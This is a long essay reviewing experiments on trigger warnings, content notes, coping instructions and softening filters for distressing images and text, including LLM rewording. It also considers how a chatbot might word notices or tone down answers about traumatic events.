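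The two experiments gave people different decisions to make. A viewer who can just as easily pick another video loses little by heeding a warning, while a participant halfway through a task has to interrupt it. Such differences may partly explain why the meta-analysis found mixed results on avoidance. Gainsburg and Earl also studied the general population and did not test people with PTSD separately. Their result shows that a warning can lead some people to avoid a video when they have something else to watch, but not that those people are trauma survivors.

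### A week of warnings in daily life

Laboratory studies show people distressing pictures that they might never have come across on their own. To see what happens in ordinary life, Bridgland, Moeck and Takarangi (2025) followed 261 people aged 17 to 25 for seven days. Participants first filled in questionnaires on trauma, PTSD symptoms, depression, anxiety and wellbeing. Each day they then recorded whether they had seen any trigger warnings on social media, what the warnings were for and whether they had looked at the content.

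Nearly half of participants saw at least one warning during the week, and those who did averaged about four. According to PsyPost, most of the warnings were on Instagram, TikTok and Twitter, most often for violence, physical injury or sexually explicit material. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still chose to view the content. People with a trauma history or more PTSD symptoms were no more likely than others to avoid it.

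The 90% figure seems to include everyone who looked at least some of the time, since PsyPost reports that about 11% of those who saw warnings avoided the material every time. More than a third always looked. About half looked at some items and skipped others, although most people leaned heavily toward looking. Someone who views a warned clip of a street fight but skips one of a dog being beaten would count among the 90%, even though they are using warnings much as their defenders intend.

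More than half gave curiosity as their main reason for looking. Among those who skipped something, some were not interested, and others avoided particular kinds of material, such as animal cruelty or depictions of death. A few said the material felt overwhelming or clashed with their mood. These reasons also suggest that people decided case by case.

The result for PTSD symptoms is tentative. If about 125 people saw a warning, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25 between symptoms and avoidance, but it could well have missed a weaker one. A total symptom score is also a crude measure of who needs a warning. A man who was badly burned may skip every video of a fire but watch anything else, which would give him a high symptom score and a low rate of avoidance. PsyPost notes that people might respond differently to a warning about sexual assault than to one about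 medical procedures. A fairer test would compare survivors' responses to warnings about their own kind of trauma with their responses to other warnings.

The diary also can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's behavior, because nobody recorded how often participants viewed similar material without a warning. Participants saw only what appeared in their own feeds, so someone who had already blocked accounts that post violent clips might have gone all week without a warning. The people best at avoiding distressing material may therefore be missing from the figures.

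### Why people look

Bridgland's main explanation for why people look is that warnings are vague. People who see only "TW" or "sensitive content" know that something is being kept from them but not what it is, so they look to find out. Negative information may also seem more valuable or unusual than everyday information, which would make looking more tempting. This explanation fits the questionnaire results in *Beyond the blur* (Simister, 2024), where the reasons people agreed with most strongly were about seeking information, such as being "eager to learn what the image was". They also uncovered images most often when the screens gave no information about them, and adding some information reduced the number of people who looked.

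Bridgland also mentions the "forbidden fruit" effect, in which people want something more because it is restricted. This effect is easily confused with the information gap, but the two suggest different ways to write a warning. If people look because they don't know what is there, telling them should reduce the temptation. If they look because someone seems to be discouraging them, a clearer description might not help, but a more neutral tone might.

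However, people are still curious when they know what they will see. In *Choosing the negative*, Oosterwijk (2017) gave people brief previews of two images and let them choose which to view. They preferred scenes of people involved in death, violence or harm, such as a war scene, to neutral pictures. They did not prefer close-ups of injuries, such as a mutilated face, but still chose them about 35% of the time. The pattern held when written descriptions replaced the visual previews. A follow-up, *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, used explicit descriptions, such as one of a soldier kicking a civilian in the head. It distinguishes wanting to see such an image from liking it, and its task measures only the wanting.

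Some of this viewing is probably not in people's interests. One diary participant, quoted in The Independent's *Trigger warnings could encourage people to keep watching offensive content*, said, "Sometimes my brain wants to be triggered, so it grabs my attention more." When people deliberately seek out reminders of their own trauma, researchers call it self-triggering. Bridgland told PsyPost that bingeing on negative content to the point of distress, or often needing to avoid it, is likely a sign of an underlying problem that needs therapy. A warning is unlikely to help much with either.

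### Avoidance and exposure therapy

Some psychologists worry about people who do heed warnings, because avoidance can help maintain PTSD. A survivor who leaves the room whenever a car crash comes on television gets immediate relief, which makes leaving more likely next time, and never finds out whether the fear would have faded. Sanson, who led the film and story experiments, suggests in PsyPost's *Trigger warnings are trivially helpful at reducing negative mood and intrusive thoughts* that repeated warnings may encourage people to avoid negative material, but the experiments did not test cumulative effects.

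The worry has some force because exposure therapy, an effective treatment for PTSD and phobias, has patients deliberately face memories or reminders of the trauma, with a therapist's help, instead of escaping them. But this does not mean that survivors benefit from coming across graphic material by accident. *A nervous wait* points out that exposure therapy requires prolonged contact with the feared thing as well as guidance, and scrolling past a picture offers neither. Patients also agree to the exposure and can plan it with the therapist, while an unexpected video of an assault comes with no preparation and no one to talk to afterwards.

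Enough unplanned exposure may even do harm. *A nervous wait* cites research linking longer exposure to graphic media with more traumatic stress symptoms, and a study of journalists in which those who saw graphic content more often had more symptoms of PTSD, depression and anxiety. These are correlations, and people who are already distressed may seek out more of this material. Still, the findings don't suggest that removing warnings would work as a treatment for survivors.

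If warnings hardly change what people view, they can't be causing much harmful avoidance in the population as a whole, so critics should be careful about making both objections. Warnings could still encourage avoidance in a small group who heed every warning about anything connected with their trauma. The diary study doesn't show whether such a group exists, but the reasons people gave for skipping content, such as their mood or a dislike of animal cruelty, don't suggest that it does.

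### What skipping does for those who skip

About 11% of the diary participants who saw warnings, perhaps 14 people, always skipped the material. That is too few to say much about as a group, but a warning that only one person in ten uses could be well worth having if it prevents that person from having a panic attack and makes the other nine briefly uneasy.

In interviews for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, one participant described scrolling past triggering posts to avoid being set back, and others said that blurs and warnings let them choose what to view. Participants also said that a warning had to name self-harm or suicide to be effective. An interviewee in *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* had only been able to scroll past posts with warnings about self-harm pictures for the last year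 or so: "before then I wouldn't have been able to". Whether a study counted this person as viewing or avoiding such posts would therefore have depended on when it took place. *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums* also predicts that people's preferences will change with their mental health, and treats tags, warnings and descriptive titles as ways to help them decide what to open and when.

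These people believe that skipping helps them, and they may be right, but their accounts don't show what would have happened if they had looked. The diary study can't show this either, because it didn't measure how anyone felt after viewing or skipping. Even if it had, comparing the two groups would have been misleading, because people who skip may be more sensitive, less interested or more tired.

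Other studies give only hints of the size of the benefit. In the mock feed, anxiety rose about as much in people who left some pictures covered as in those who uncovered them all. Across all participants, those who uncovered more pictures became more anxious, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Nearly everyone had seen at least one unpleasant picture, so the study provides little evidence about people who avoid them completely. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a 2017 study in which 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress was highest immediately afterwards and lower two days and two weeks later. Students who met criteria for a provisional PTSD diagnosis were more distressed at all three points, probably because of their existing symptoms.

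A warning probably spares most readers a brief upset. It may spare a few people much more, but testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigned survivors to the same feed with or without warnings, let them skip whatever they liked, and followed them for several days. It should also record whether people returned later to what they had skipped, because most of the experiments described here would count a delay as avoidance.

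### Choosing to read on in a chat

The 11% avoidance rate on social media probably overestimates how many chatbot users would avoid content after a warning, because they have usually chosen the subject themselves. The diary study is a better guide to open-ended requests, such as asking for a summary of the day's news.

Layout also affects whether a warning gives readers a choice. Instagram hides a sensitive picture until the user taps on it, but a chatbot's warning usually arrives with the answer, so a reader may take in the first distressing sentence before deciding whether to read it. To offer a real choice, the chatbot would have to wait for a reply after the warning, or put the hardest material at the end so that readers can stop before reaching it. Waiting would require every user to send an extra message, including the large majority who would read on.

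A chatbot can at least avoid the vagueness that seems to make people look. A warning like "Some of this may be upsetting" hides what the content is, as a blurred picture does. If a user asks about a war hero's life, the chatbot can say "the last part covers his suicide" so that the user knows what they would be choosing to read.

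## Experiments on what a warning says

A notice such as "the last part covers his suicide" describes the content without predicting how the reader will feel. Most of the warnings that psychologists have tested predict distress and say little about the content. Bellet and colleagues warned readers that a passage was disturbing and might cause anxiety, but not that it contained a murder. Gainsburg and Earl define trigger warnings as warnings of "anticipated negative affect", or bad feelings to come. Classroom warnings vary more. According to *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, some give only a topic, such as domestic violence, while others list possible reactions and local mental health services.

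Naming the content in a warning does not seem to be enough to make it less upsetting. Sanson and colleagues told some viewers to expect "graphic footage of a fatal car crash", according to PsyPost, and those viewers felt about as bad afterwards as viewers who had no warning. More recent experiments have tested whether naming the content has other benefits, such as fewer intrusions, and whether advice on coping reduces distress.

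### Vague and detailed warnings before a film

Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues compared different wordings in *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (2026). In one experiment, which Setionago describes in detail, the researchers recruited 143 healthy adults aged 18 to 65, about two-thirds of them women, and randomly assigned them to one of three notices. The first group read a detailed warning that described the violence in a film and mentioned possible reactions, such as anxiety or intrusive memories. The second read only that the content might be distressing. The third saw a standard age restriction. Everyone then watched the 12-minute film, which had scenes of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident.

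Before and after the film, participants rated their anxiety and how well they expected to cope with intrusive memories. For the next three days, they recorded in a diary how often unwanted memories of the film came and how distressing they were. Sanson and colleagues had counted intrusive thoughts for only about three minutes, so they could have missed any that came that night or the next day.

Neither warning affected anxiety before or after the film. But people who read the vague warning had significantly more intrusive memories over the three days than those who read the detailed one. They were also less confident after the film that they could cope with such memories. The group with the age notice did not have the extra intrusions, which suggests that the vague warning increased them rather than that the detailed one prevented them. Overall distress scores were similar in all three groups.

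These results support choosing a detailed warning over a vague one, but not over no warning. Willems and colleagues presented a poster on two independent studies of wording at the Association for Psychological Science convention in Barcelona in May 2026. Its abstract concludes that warnings are "most beneficial" when they specify the content and outline the emotional reactions it may cause. For the film experiment, "least harmful" would be more accurate. The abstract does not separate the results of the two studies, so it is unclear whether the extra intrusions appeared in both.

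The researchers suggest that people given a vague warning expect a threat without knowing what it is, so they stay on the lookout for it, and this extra attention makes the memories come back more easily. *What makes a trauma ‘pathological’?*, by Herzog, Willems and Wirkner, provides some support. In that experiment, which also used distressing films to produce intrusions, people who perceived more threat had more intrusions, and the fear they felt during the clips did not explain the link. That would fit the odd pattern in the warning experiment, where intrusions differed between groups but anxiety did not. However, Herzog and colleagues studied threat during the film, not a warning before it, and the two research teams share members.

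The result also fits poorly with the nocebo account. Only the detailed warning mentioned intrusive memories, so on that account its readers should have had the most, but they had fewer than people who read the vague warning. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that naming a symptom will produce it. However, the detailed warning added both a description of the film and a list of possible reactions. The description may have produced all the benefit, while the list had no effect or even did some harm. To find out, researchers would need four groups, whose warnings included both additions, only the description, only the list, or neither.

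The experiment had only about 48 people per group. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, a difference has to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and the true difference has to be nearly 0.6 for the study to have an 80% chance of finding it. Small studies that find a significant difference therefore tend to exaggerate its size. The lack of a difference in anxiety is also weak evidence. If warnings raise anxiety beforehand by 0.43 standard deviations, as the meta-analysis estimated, an experiment this small would detect the rise only a little more than half the time.

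The finding on confidence came from a questionnaire, as did the 2018 result on vulnerability, which did not replicate, so it calls for the same caution. The finding of extra intrusions is more interesting because participants recorded them over several days, but it also needs replication, preferably by another laboratory and with survivors. It is also unclear how carefully participants read the notices.

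Participants in all three groups, including the one given only an age notice, reported feeling respected and free to choose. The result therefore does not show that the warnings contributed anything, though Setionago takes it as a sign that people appreciate them.

### Descriptions on blurred pictures

A description could also help by changing what people choose to view. In Simister's mock Instagram feed, people uncovered pictures less often when the screen covering them described what they showed.

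A randomized trial in Britain, *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?*, found a similar effect on a broader choice. People joining a simulated social media platform could choose to see all types of content or a reduced amount of sensitive content. With neither option selected in advance, 24% chose the reduced version, and the share rose to 29% when the page also described what "sensitive content" meant. The default setting had a larger effect, as only 15% switched to the reduced version when the full one was already selected.

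A clearer description might make people more anxious, though, because they know there is a dead body behind the blur. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025) describes two experiments that tested this. The first compared the rise in people's anxiety when they saw screens with no description, a brief one or a detailed one. Brief descriptions made no apparent difference, but detailed ones raised anxiety more than the other screens did.

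In the second experiment, participants saw a single screen, with or without a brief description, and could uncover the picture. Most did, and those who looked found it about equally distressing with or without the description.

That second comparison is less reliable because only participants who chose to uncover the picture rated it. The researchers assigned the screens at random, but if the description led the most sensitive people to leave the picture covered, the people who rated it after reading a description would have been less sensitive, on average, than those who rated it without one. Similar ratings could then hide a small increase in distress. Most people uncovered the picture in either case, so the bias is probably modest.

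The extra anxiety from detailed descriptions may not conflict with the film experiment, where the detailed warning did better than the vague one, because the two experiments measured different things. The Flinders researchers measured anxiety at the time, while the advantage in the film experiment was in intrusions over the following days. The detailed warnings may also have revealed different amounts. A warning for a 12-minute film can name its main events and still leave nearly everything unseen, while a long description of a single picture can give away most of what it shows. A person who reads about a crushed leg has already imagined it before deciding whether to look.

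Some official advice already favors short descriptions. *Mit Content Notes auf sensible Themen aufmerksam machen* (2025), from the office of Germany's federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM), recommends "content notes" of a few keywords so that anyone, whether or not they have experienced sexual violence, can decide whether to watch, read or listen. The office considers the term "trigger warning" problematic, partly because people increasingly use "trigger" in a loose, everyday sense. A few keywords are close to the brief descriptions that added no detectable anxiety, though the recommendation is professional guidance rather than experimental evidence.

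### Adding a way to cope

Neither a vague warning nor a description of the content tells people how to cope with distress when it comes. Bridgland told Community Practitioner's *Australia & US* that "we need more strategies to give people". A list of mental health services, which some classroom warnings include, may be useful later but does little for someone in the middle of reading a difficult page. The Flinders researchers therefore tried two strategies that people can use immediately.

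The first is distraction, or turning attention away from the upsetting material. A person looking at a photograph of a bombed street might plan dinner or go over the route home. The second is reappraisal, in which the person keeps thinking about the material but changes its meaning. They might tell themselves that ambulances have arrived and that the injured are getting help. *Does emotion regulation flexibility work?* makes the same distinction and treats the ability to switch between the two as a skill, since neither suits every situation.

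*Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) reports two studies. In the first, the researchers trained participants in distraction and reappraisal, then showed them negative pictures. A warning screen before each picture told participants to use one of the two techniques or gave no instruction. Participants reported less distress with either instruction than with none. In the second study, the researchers tested only distraction, randomly assigning participants to receive that instruction or none. Those who received it again reported less distress.

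This is the most encouraging result so far for people who want warnings to help, because the improvement was in distress after exposure, which ordinary warnings fail to reduce. It also supports Bridgland's explanation of why they fail. But the abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the improvement would be large enough to matter to a survivor.

Part of the improvement may also come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who reads an instruction meant to make a picture less upsetting, then rates how upsetting it was, can easily guess the expected answer. This is a particular problem in the first study, where each person saw screens with and without instructions and could compare them. Bodily measures such as heart rate would help, as would a comparison group given an equally confident but useless instruction.

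The techniques also have different drawbacks. Distraction suits a picture that someone comes across in a feed and doesn't need to study. It suits reading less well, because someone who thinks about something else while reading a page will probably have to read it again. Reappraisal lets the person keep paying attention, but it takes more effort, and the evidence for it on warning screens comes from people who had just practiced it, which few chatbot users will have done. It can also be hard to apply to real events, because a hopeful interpretation of a rape or a massacre may be false, and a survivor may find the suggestion insulting.

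### Three notices for one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how the jury reached its verdict in a sexual assault trial. The answer has four paragraphs, and the third summarizes what the complainant told the court. The chatbot could put one of these notices at the top:

- Vague: "Warning: some readers may find this answer distressing."
- Descriptive: "The third paragraph summarizes the complainant's testimony about the assault. The others cover the charges, the defense and the verdict."
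- Descriptive with a coping step: "The third paragraph summarizes the complainant's testimony about the assault. The others cover the charges, the defense and the verdict. If the testimony is hard to read, try turning your attention to something else for a moment before you go on."

The vague notice has the weakest support. The earlier experiments suggest that it would make readers somewhat more anxious without making the testimony less upsetting. The film experiment suggests that readers might also have more intrusive memories afterward than they would with no notice. However, participants in that experiment had not asked to see the film, whereas the chatbot user has requested the material and is uncertain only about how graphic the answer will be. If uncertainty causes the extra intrusive memories, the chatbot user should have fewer of them. The experiments on wording have not tested this,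 because none of them used material that participants had requested.

The descriptive notice should cause no more anxiety than the vague one and should lead more people to skip the third paragraph. Those who read that paragraph will probably feel as bad as they would have without the notice. The notice's main benefit is that a reader who wants only the verdict can find it without reading about the assault, and a law student can go straight to the testimony. Unlike the detailed warning in the film experiment, the notice does not list possible reactions. Following the poster's recommendation would mean adding them, perhaps as "you may have unwanted memories of this afterwards". The evidence does not yet justify putting that sentence above an ordinary answer, especially since warnings aimed at trauma survivors may make the trauma seem more central to them, at least for a short time.

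The notice should also be short, because a detailed description of a written paragraph, unlike a description of a photograph, soon becomes another version of the original. If the notice listed each act the complainant described, a reader who wanted to avoid the testimony would already have read much of it.

The coping step is the only addition with experimental evidence that it might make the testimony itself less distressing, but it is also the furthest from what researchers have tested. Their participants looked at pictures, while the user has to follow a paragraph. The example sentence suggests pausing between stretches of reading, rather than using distraction during them, because a chatbot user can stop at any point and come back. This is more practical, but it is a different technique, so the Flinders results may not apply. The most upsetting part for a survivor may be a memory of their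 own assault that the testimony brings back, and an instruction that helps with a stranger's photograph might do little for that memory.

Warnings may also have less distress to reduce when the material is written. PsyPost's *Students with trauma are not more likely to be triggered when reading* (2022) describes an experiment in which American students read passages about physical and sexual assault after different types of warning. Of these experiments, it is the closest to reading a chatbot's answer. The passages caused little distress, regardless of the type of warning or the students' trauma history or PTSD scores. A warning's wording may matter less for text than for film, or the passages may have been too mild for any warning to make a difference. A mild average reaction also does not rule out strong reactions in some readers, such as the students with probable PTSD in the 2017 study.

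People may not welcome the coping advice either. A reporter checking the facts of the trial doesn't need it, and a survivor may feel that the chatbot is treating them like a patient. The film experiment asked participants whether they felt respected, but none of its notices included a coping instruction. Unlike a printed warning, a chatbot can leave out the advice at first and offer it if the user mentions that the testimony is hard to read.

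## Experiments on softening images and text

Unlike a warning, softening changes the material itself, so it might help people who ignore warnings or decide to look anyway. Most experiments on softening come from content moderation, where people paid by social media companies decide whether posts break the rules. Moderators, like journalists who check war footage, can't simply skip what upsets them. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta already lets its moderators blur pictures or turn them grey, but that there is little research on how to protect people in this work.

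### Why softening might help or backfire

Color attracts attention and strengthens a picture's emotional effect, and people associate red in particular with negative emotions. Brain regions involved in emotional arousal are less active when people see a picture in greyscale. Blur hides details that make a picture upsetting, such as wounds, weapons and facial expressions. Greyscale and blur may also make the scene feel further away. McDonough and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which psychological distance, such as recalling an event as an onlooker would, reduced emotional reactions by about half a standard deviation.

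On the other hand, people tend to fill in what they can't see. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may picture a corpse when the photograph shows a person asleep, and a dark puddle in a grey picture may look like blood. Imagining the missing parts could also link the picture to more of what the viewer already knows, so that more things remind them of it later. Softening might therefore make a picture easier to look at but more likely to return as an intrusive memory. An experiment has to measure intrusions as well as mood to detect this.

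### Grey and blurred pictures in a mock moderation job

Psychologists at Flinders University, some of whom had also studied Instagram's screens, did this in two experiments published in 2026. They recruited Americans online, taught them rules modeled on Facebook's and asked them to judge whether 32 pictures broke the rules. Twenty-four of the pictures were negative, showing things like dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. Few participants had worked as moderators, but 14 moderators who reviewed the task agreed it reflected their job.

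In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see the pictures unmodified, in greyscale or blurred. They adjusted the blur to hide disturbing details while still letting people tell what each picture showed. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then recorded their intrusions during five minutes of reading, much as in Sanson's film experiments.

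Softening made no detectable difference to how much the task upset people. All three groups had similar increases in negative mood and anxiety and similar decreases in positive mood. The Bayes factors favored no effect by about 20 to 1 for negative mood and 25 to 1 for anxiety. The groups also gave similar ratings of how vivid, distressing and unwanted their intrusions were.

The effect on the number of intrusions is less certain. People who saw blurred pictures had about 42% more intrusions than those who saw the originals, but the plausible range ran from 6% fewer to about twice as many, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It does fit the worry about imagination, since people in the blur group reported putting "a lot" of effort into imagining the missing details. However, the study's measurements could not show whether that effort caused intrusions.

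Real moderators choose whether to soften a picture, and they might feel better simply because they expect softening to help. In the second experiment, 365 new participants therefore chose one format for the whole task. Most (70%) kept the originals, while 16% chose greyscale and 14% chose blur. About half of those who kept the originals said they wanted to judge accurately. A few objected to censorship or didn't want to leave the pictures to their imagination.

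People who had chosen a softened format were no less anxious afterwards than the others. They had about as many intrusions (8.8 on average, against 9.2) but found them more distressing (d = 0.31). Their negative mood rose slightly less (d = −0.18), but this difference was not statistically significant, and the Bayesian evidence against an effect was weak. About two-thirds of those who chose greyscale, and half of those who chose blur, still said it had made the pictures less impactful.

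The second experiment can't show whether softening works, because people chose their own format. Those who picked grey or blur mostly wanted to reduce the pictures' impact, and may already have been more sensitive. If they would have found the originals more upsetting than other people would, similar final scores could hide a real benefit. The first experiment doesn't have this problem. With about 100 people per group, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups, so a substantial benefit from these particular filters is unlikely, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

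McDonough and colleagues tested another way of creating distance in the same mock job. Guides for journalists suggest imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. The researchers asked 100 people to do this, reminded them three times during the task, and compared them with 102 people who got no such instruction. The instruction had no detectable effect on mood, anxiety or intrusions. Possibly, briefly changing how people view a picture has little effect while they still have to study it closely enough to judge it.

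### Earlier results that looked better

Earlier studies had been more encouraging. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan reported the trial with the most realistic setting, in which working moderators at Google reviewed unaltered pictures for two weeks and softened ones for the next two. Positive mood rose among the 76 who switched to greyscale but fell among the 37 who switched to blur, which irritated them. Negative mood did not change reliably in either group, so the trial did not show that greyscale made moderators less distressed.

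The results for artistic filters were stronger. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of blur with three AI filters that redrew photographs as a black-and-white drawing, a lightly colored drawing or a Renaissance-style painting. The 107 participants, mostly journalists and human rights investigators, rated seven negative feelings, such as "upset" and "afraid", from 1 to 5 for both the filtered and the original pictures.

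The black-and-white drawing filter reduced the average rating from 2.16 to 1.50, which is the 30% reduction that the researchers report and roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Of 107 people, 104 could still say what the drawing showed. One participant described a dead man on the floor in front of two other people, and noticed that one of them was wearing flip-flops. Blurring the whole picture reduced the rating by 26%, but only seven people could tell what was in it.

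Those percentages can't be used to rank the filters, because in this part of the study each filter was applied to a different photograph. The painting filter produced a larger reduction than the drawing filter's 38%, but it was applied to a more upsetting photograph. In a second part, participants compared all five filters on the same four photographs. They rated the black-and-white drawings least disturbing, at 2.0 out of 5, and full blur more disturbing, at 3.0, even though it showed far less of the image.

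That ranking suggests that viewers react to more than the detail they can see. Participants saw several versions of each photograph, so they may have known what the blur was hiding. One said that filters sometimes "remove information and make you imagine whatever you want", and another found an injured person in a painting disturbing because the figure was unclear. A drawing may work better than blur because it leaves viewers less to imagine.

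Cartoons may have a similar advantage in video. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* tested six techniques in one online experiment and two controlled studies of video moderation. Turning the footage into a cartoon significantly reduced negative emotions, as did showing pleasant videos in between.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, let viewers control the blur instead. They recruited online workers to sort pictures as sexual, graphic or safe, and each worker used one of six designs. One design showed the original pictures, and two had a fixed blur. The other three started with a strong blur, which workers could adjust with a slider in one design, remove permanently from small areas by clicking in another, and remove briefly from an area by moving the mouse over it in the third.

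Workers with the slider reported significantly more positive mood than those who saw the originals. Those who uncovered areas with the mouse expected the job to be less exhausting. About 18% agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals. However, none of the three adjustable designs reduced negative mood. The clicking version was, if anything, more tiring, and 51% of its users expected to feel drained.

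### Why the results disagree

The order and number of pictures each person saw may account for much of the disagreement. In the studies by Sarridis and colleagues and Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, the same people experienced both the original and the softened material. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but it also makes the purpose of the study easy to guess, as in the first study of coping instructions. Seeing the photograph may also make a drawing seem milder than it would alone. In the first Flinders experiment, each person saw only one format and had no reason to think the researchers expected it to help.

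However, guessing the purpose can't explain all the benefits, because Das and colleagues also gave each person only one design and still found some. But the percentages in their results imply only about 30 to 40 people per design, and each person judged just nine pictures, three of them graphic. The researchers compared five designs with the originals on many measures of wellbeing, so one or two significant differences could have appeared by chance. The question about feeling drained was also hypothetical, since no one had done the job for a day.

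Small samples are a poor explanation for the drawing filter's result, because the difference between filtered and original ratings was far too large to be chance. The Flinders team tested only greyscale and a mild blur, so its results don't contradict the claim that drawings help. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to see either drawings or photographs for the whole task and measure mood and intrusions as the Flinders team did.

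The studies also measured feelings at different times. Sarridis and colleagues asked how people felt while looking at a picture, whereas the Flinders team asked how they felt after seeing 32. Turning pictures into drawings might make each one easier to look at but still leave the viewer just as gloomy after a long series. The rating at the time may matter more for someone who comes across a single picture, while later mood and intrusions matter more for a moderator or a survivor reading about a war all evening.

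Control over each picture remains a plausible advantage, because Flinders participants had to make one choice for all 32 pictures. But in the study by Das and colleagues, 19% of people given a strong blur they could not remove expected to feel drained, compared with 18% of those who could uncover areas with the mouse. This suggests that seeing less may have helped, whether or not people controlled it. The main benefit of control was accuracy, which fell by about 27 percentage points with the strong fixed blur and hardly changed when people could remove it.

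The two fixed blurs also show how hard it is to reduce distress without hiding information. The Flinders blur was mild enough that participants recognized nearly all of the 14 clearest violations, but it brought no relief. The strong blur used by Das and colleagues may have made the work less stressful, but people often couldn't tell what they were judging. Of the filters in these studies, only the drawing appeared to avoid this trade-off, and it has not yet passed the stricter test.

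### Rewording hateful comments

Softening text works differently from softening images because the emotional force of text comes mostly from its meaning. Blurring a word makes it unreadable, so softening text means replacing words with milder ones. Euphemisms can make a phrase less shocking, but readers who know a euphemism also know what it stands for.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how people feel after reading softened text. The researchers asked 80 people in South Korea to moderate 100 news comments, half of them hateful, and divided them into four groups of 20. The first group read the original comments, with the target and the offensive words marked. The second saw a grey box over the name of the group under attack. The third read comments in which a language model had reworded the offensive expressions. For example, a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall"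 instead blamed them for its "embarrassing moment". The fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

All three softened versions made the hateful comments seem less severe, with average ratings of about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for the originals, but they did not leave people in a better mood. Every group's average mood score, which subtracts negative feelings from positive ones and runs from −24 to 24, fell from between 10 and 12 before the task to between about 0 and 3 after it. The two groups that read reworded comments had the lowest scores at the end, although the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Fatigue rose in all four groups.

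Participants still liked the rewording, and three-quarters of those who read only reworded comments agreed that it had protected their mental wellbeing. This gap between participants' beliefs and their mood scores resembles the result of the second Flinders experiment. But a mood questionnaire may miss some of what participants valued. For example, some said the softer wording kept them from absorbing the commenters' prejudices, an effect the study did not measure.

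Park and colleagues suggest that softening may have failed to improve mood because it made people work harder. The group that read reworded comments took 26 minutes on average, compared with 18 for those who read the originals, so they were exposed to hateful content for longer. They also tried to work out what the commenters had written. One participant recognized at once that "a person with foggy mind" was a euphemism, and another said she often imagined the worst case before deleting a comment.

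With only 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference in mood, about 0.9 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a smaller but useful benefit. Moderators also have to decode a euphemism to decide whether to delete a comment, while someone reading for information might accept the milder phrase and move on. That would probably be less tiring, but it could give the reader the wrong idea of what the writer said.

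Several journalists in the drawing study wanted to see a filtered picture first to prepare themselves for the real one. The version with clickable originals partly tests this idea. Some participants in the comment study said that this gradual approach helped them prepare, but their mood after the task was no better than anyone else's. Most participants (85%) agreed that seeing the original words helped them do the job, while only 35% thought it protected their wellbeing.

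### Rewriting news at a chosen intensity

Language models can now soften whole passages. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) describes a system that offers news in three versions: the original, a neutral rewrite, and a neutral rewrite with an added sentence of background. The system recommends a version based on a description of the reader, with the mildest for someone prone to anxiety.

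Inoshita tested the rewriting on 800 short news texts. A separate program estimated the probability that each text expressed anger, fear, sadness, joy, love or surprise. The "stimulus score" was the sum of three of these:

*S* = min(1, *p*(anger) + *p*(fear) + *p*(surprise))

The average score fell from 0.482 for the originals to 0.419 for the neutral version and 0.389 for the version with background, reductions of 13% and 19%. Software estimated these scores, and no readers reported how they felt. The score is also an odd measure of distress because it leaves out sadness. Estimated joy rose as estimated anger fell, but mainly because the six probabilities must add up to one, so the rise does not show that readers of the rewritten news would be happier.

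The effect varied by subject. With the background sentence added, the score fell by 34% for sports news but only 2% for world news, which included wars and terrorism. The neutral version had no effect on world news, and average estimated fear across all 800 texts hardly changed in either version. The system could replace exaggerated words such as "outrage", but words like "explosion" and "attack" often described what had happened, so removing them would have removed the facts being reported.

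The rewriting also made the texts harder to read. Their average score on a standard readability scale (higher is easier) fell from 40 to 30 for the neutral version and to 35 for the version with background. A second program flagged 1.9% of the neutral versions and 3.6% of the versions with background as contradicting the original, or about 15 and 29 texts in a sample of 800. That error rate may be tolerable for sports reports, but not for accounts of who killed whom.

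In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite physicians' answers and found that patients consistently preferred the rewrites for their clarity and emotional tone. The rewrites also scored as close in meaning to the originals on an automatic similarity measure. But the patients rated the answers and did not report how upset they felt after reading them, and some of the preference probably came from simpler sentences. Barone and colleagues also caution that the similarity measure can miss a wrong dose or an omitted detail. A rewritten answer about cancer could therefore score well even if it left out information about survival that the patient needed.

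### Softening an answer in a chat

None of these experiments specifically recruited trauma survivors. Participants also had to judge or rate the material, whereas chatbot users usually want to learn something. A direct test would randomly assign survivors to read a graphic or a toned-down account of the same event, then track their mood and intrusions for several days. It would also test their understanding, because a toned-down account fails if it leads readers to underestimate what happened.

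Until there is such evidence, it makes sense to treat changes of tone differently from changes of fact. If a user asks what an inquiry found about abuse at a children's home, a chatbot can drop words like "horrifying" and leave out a description of an injury that has no bearing on the findings. The benefit may be small, but the user loses nothing they asked about. If the chatbot replaces "rape" with "inappropriate contact", however, the user has to guess what happened. A survivor might imagine something worse than the inquiry found, and another reader something much less serious.

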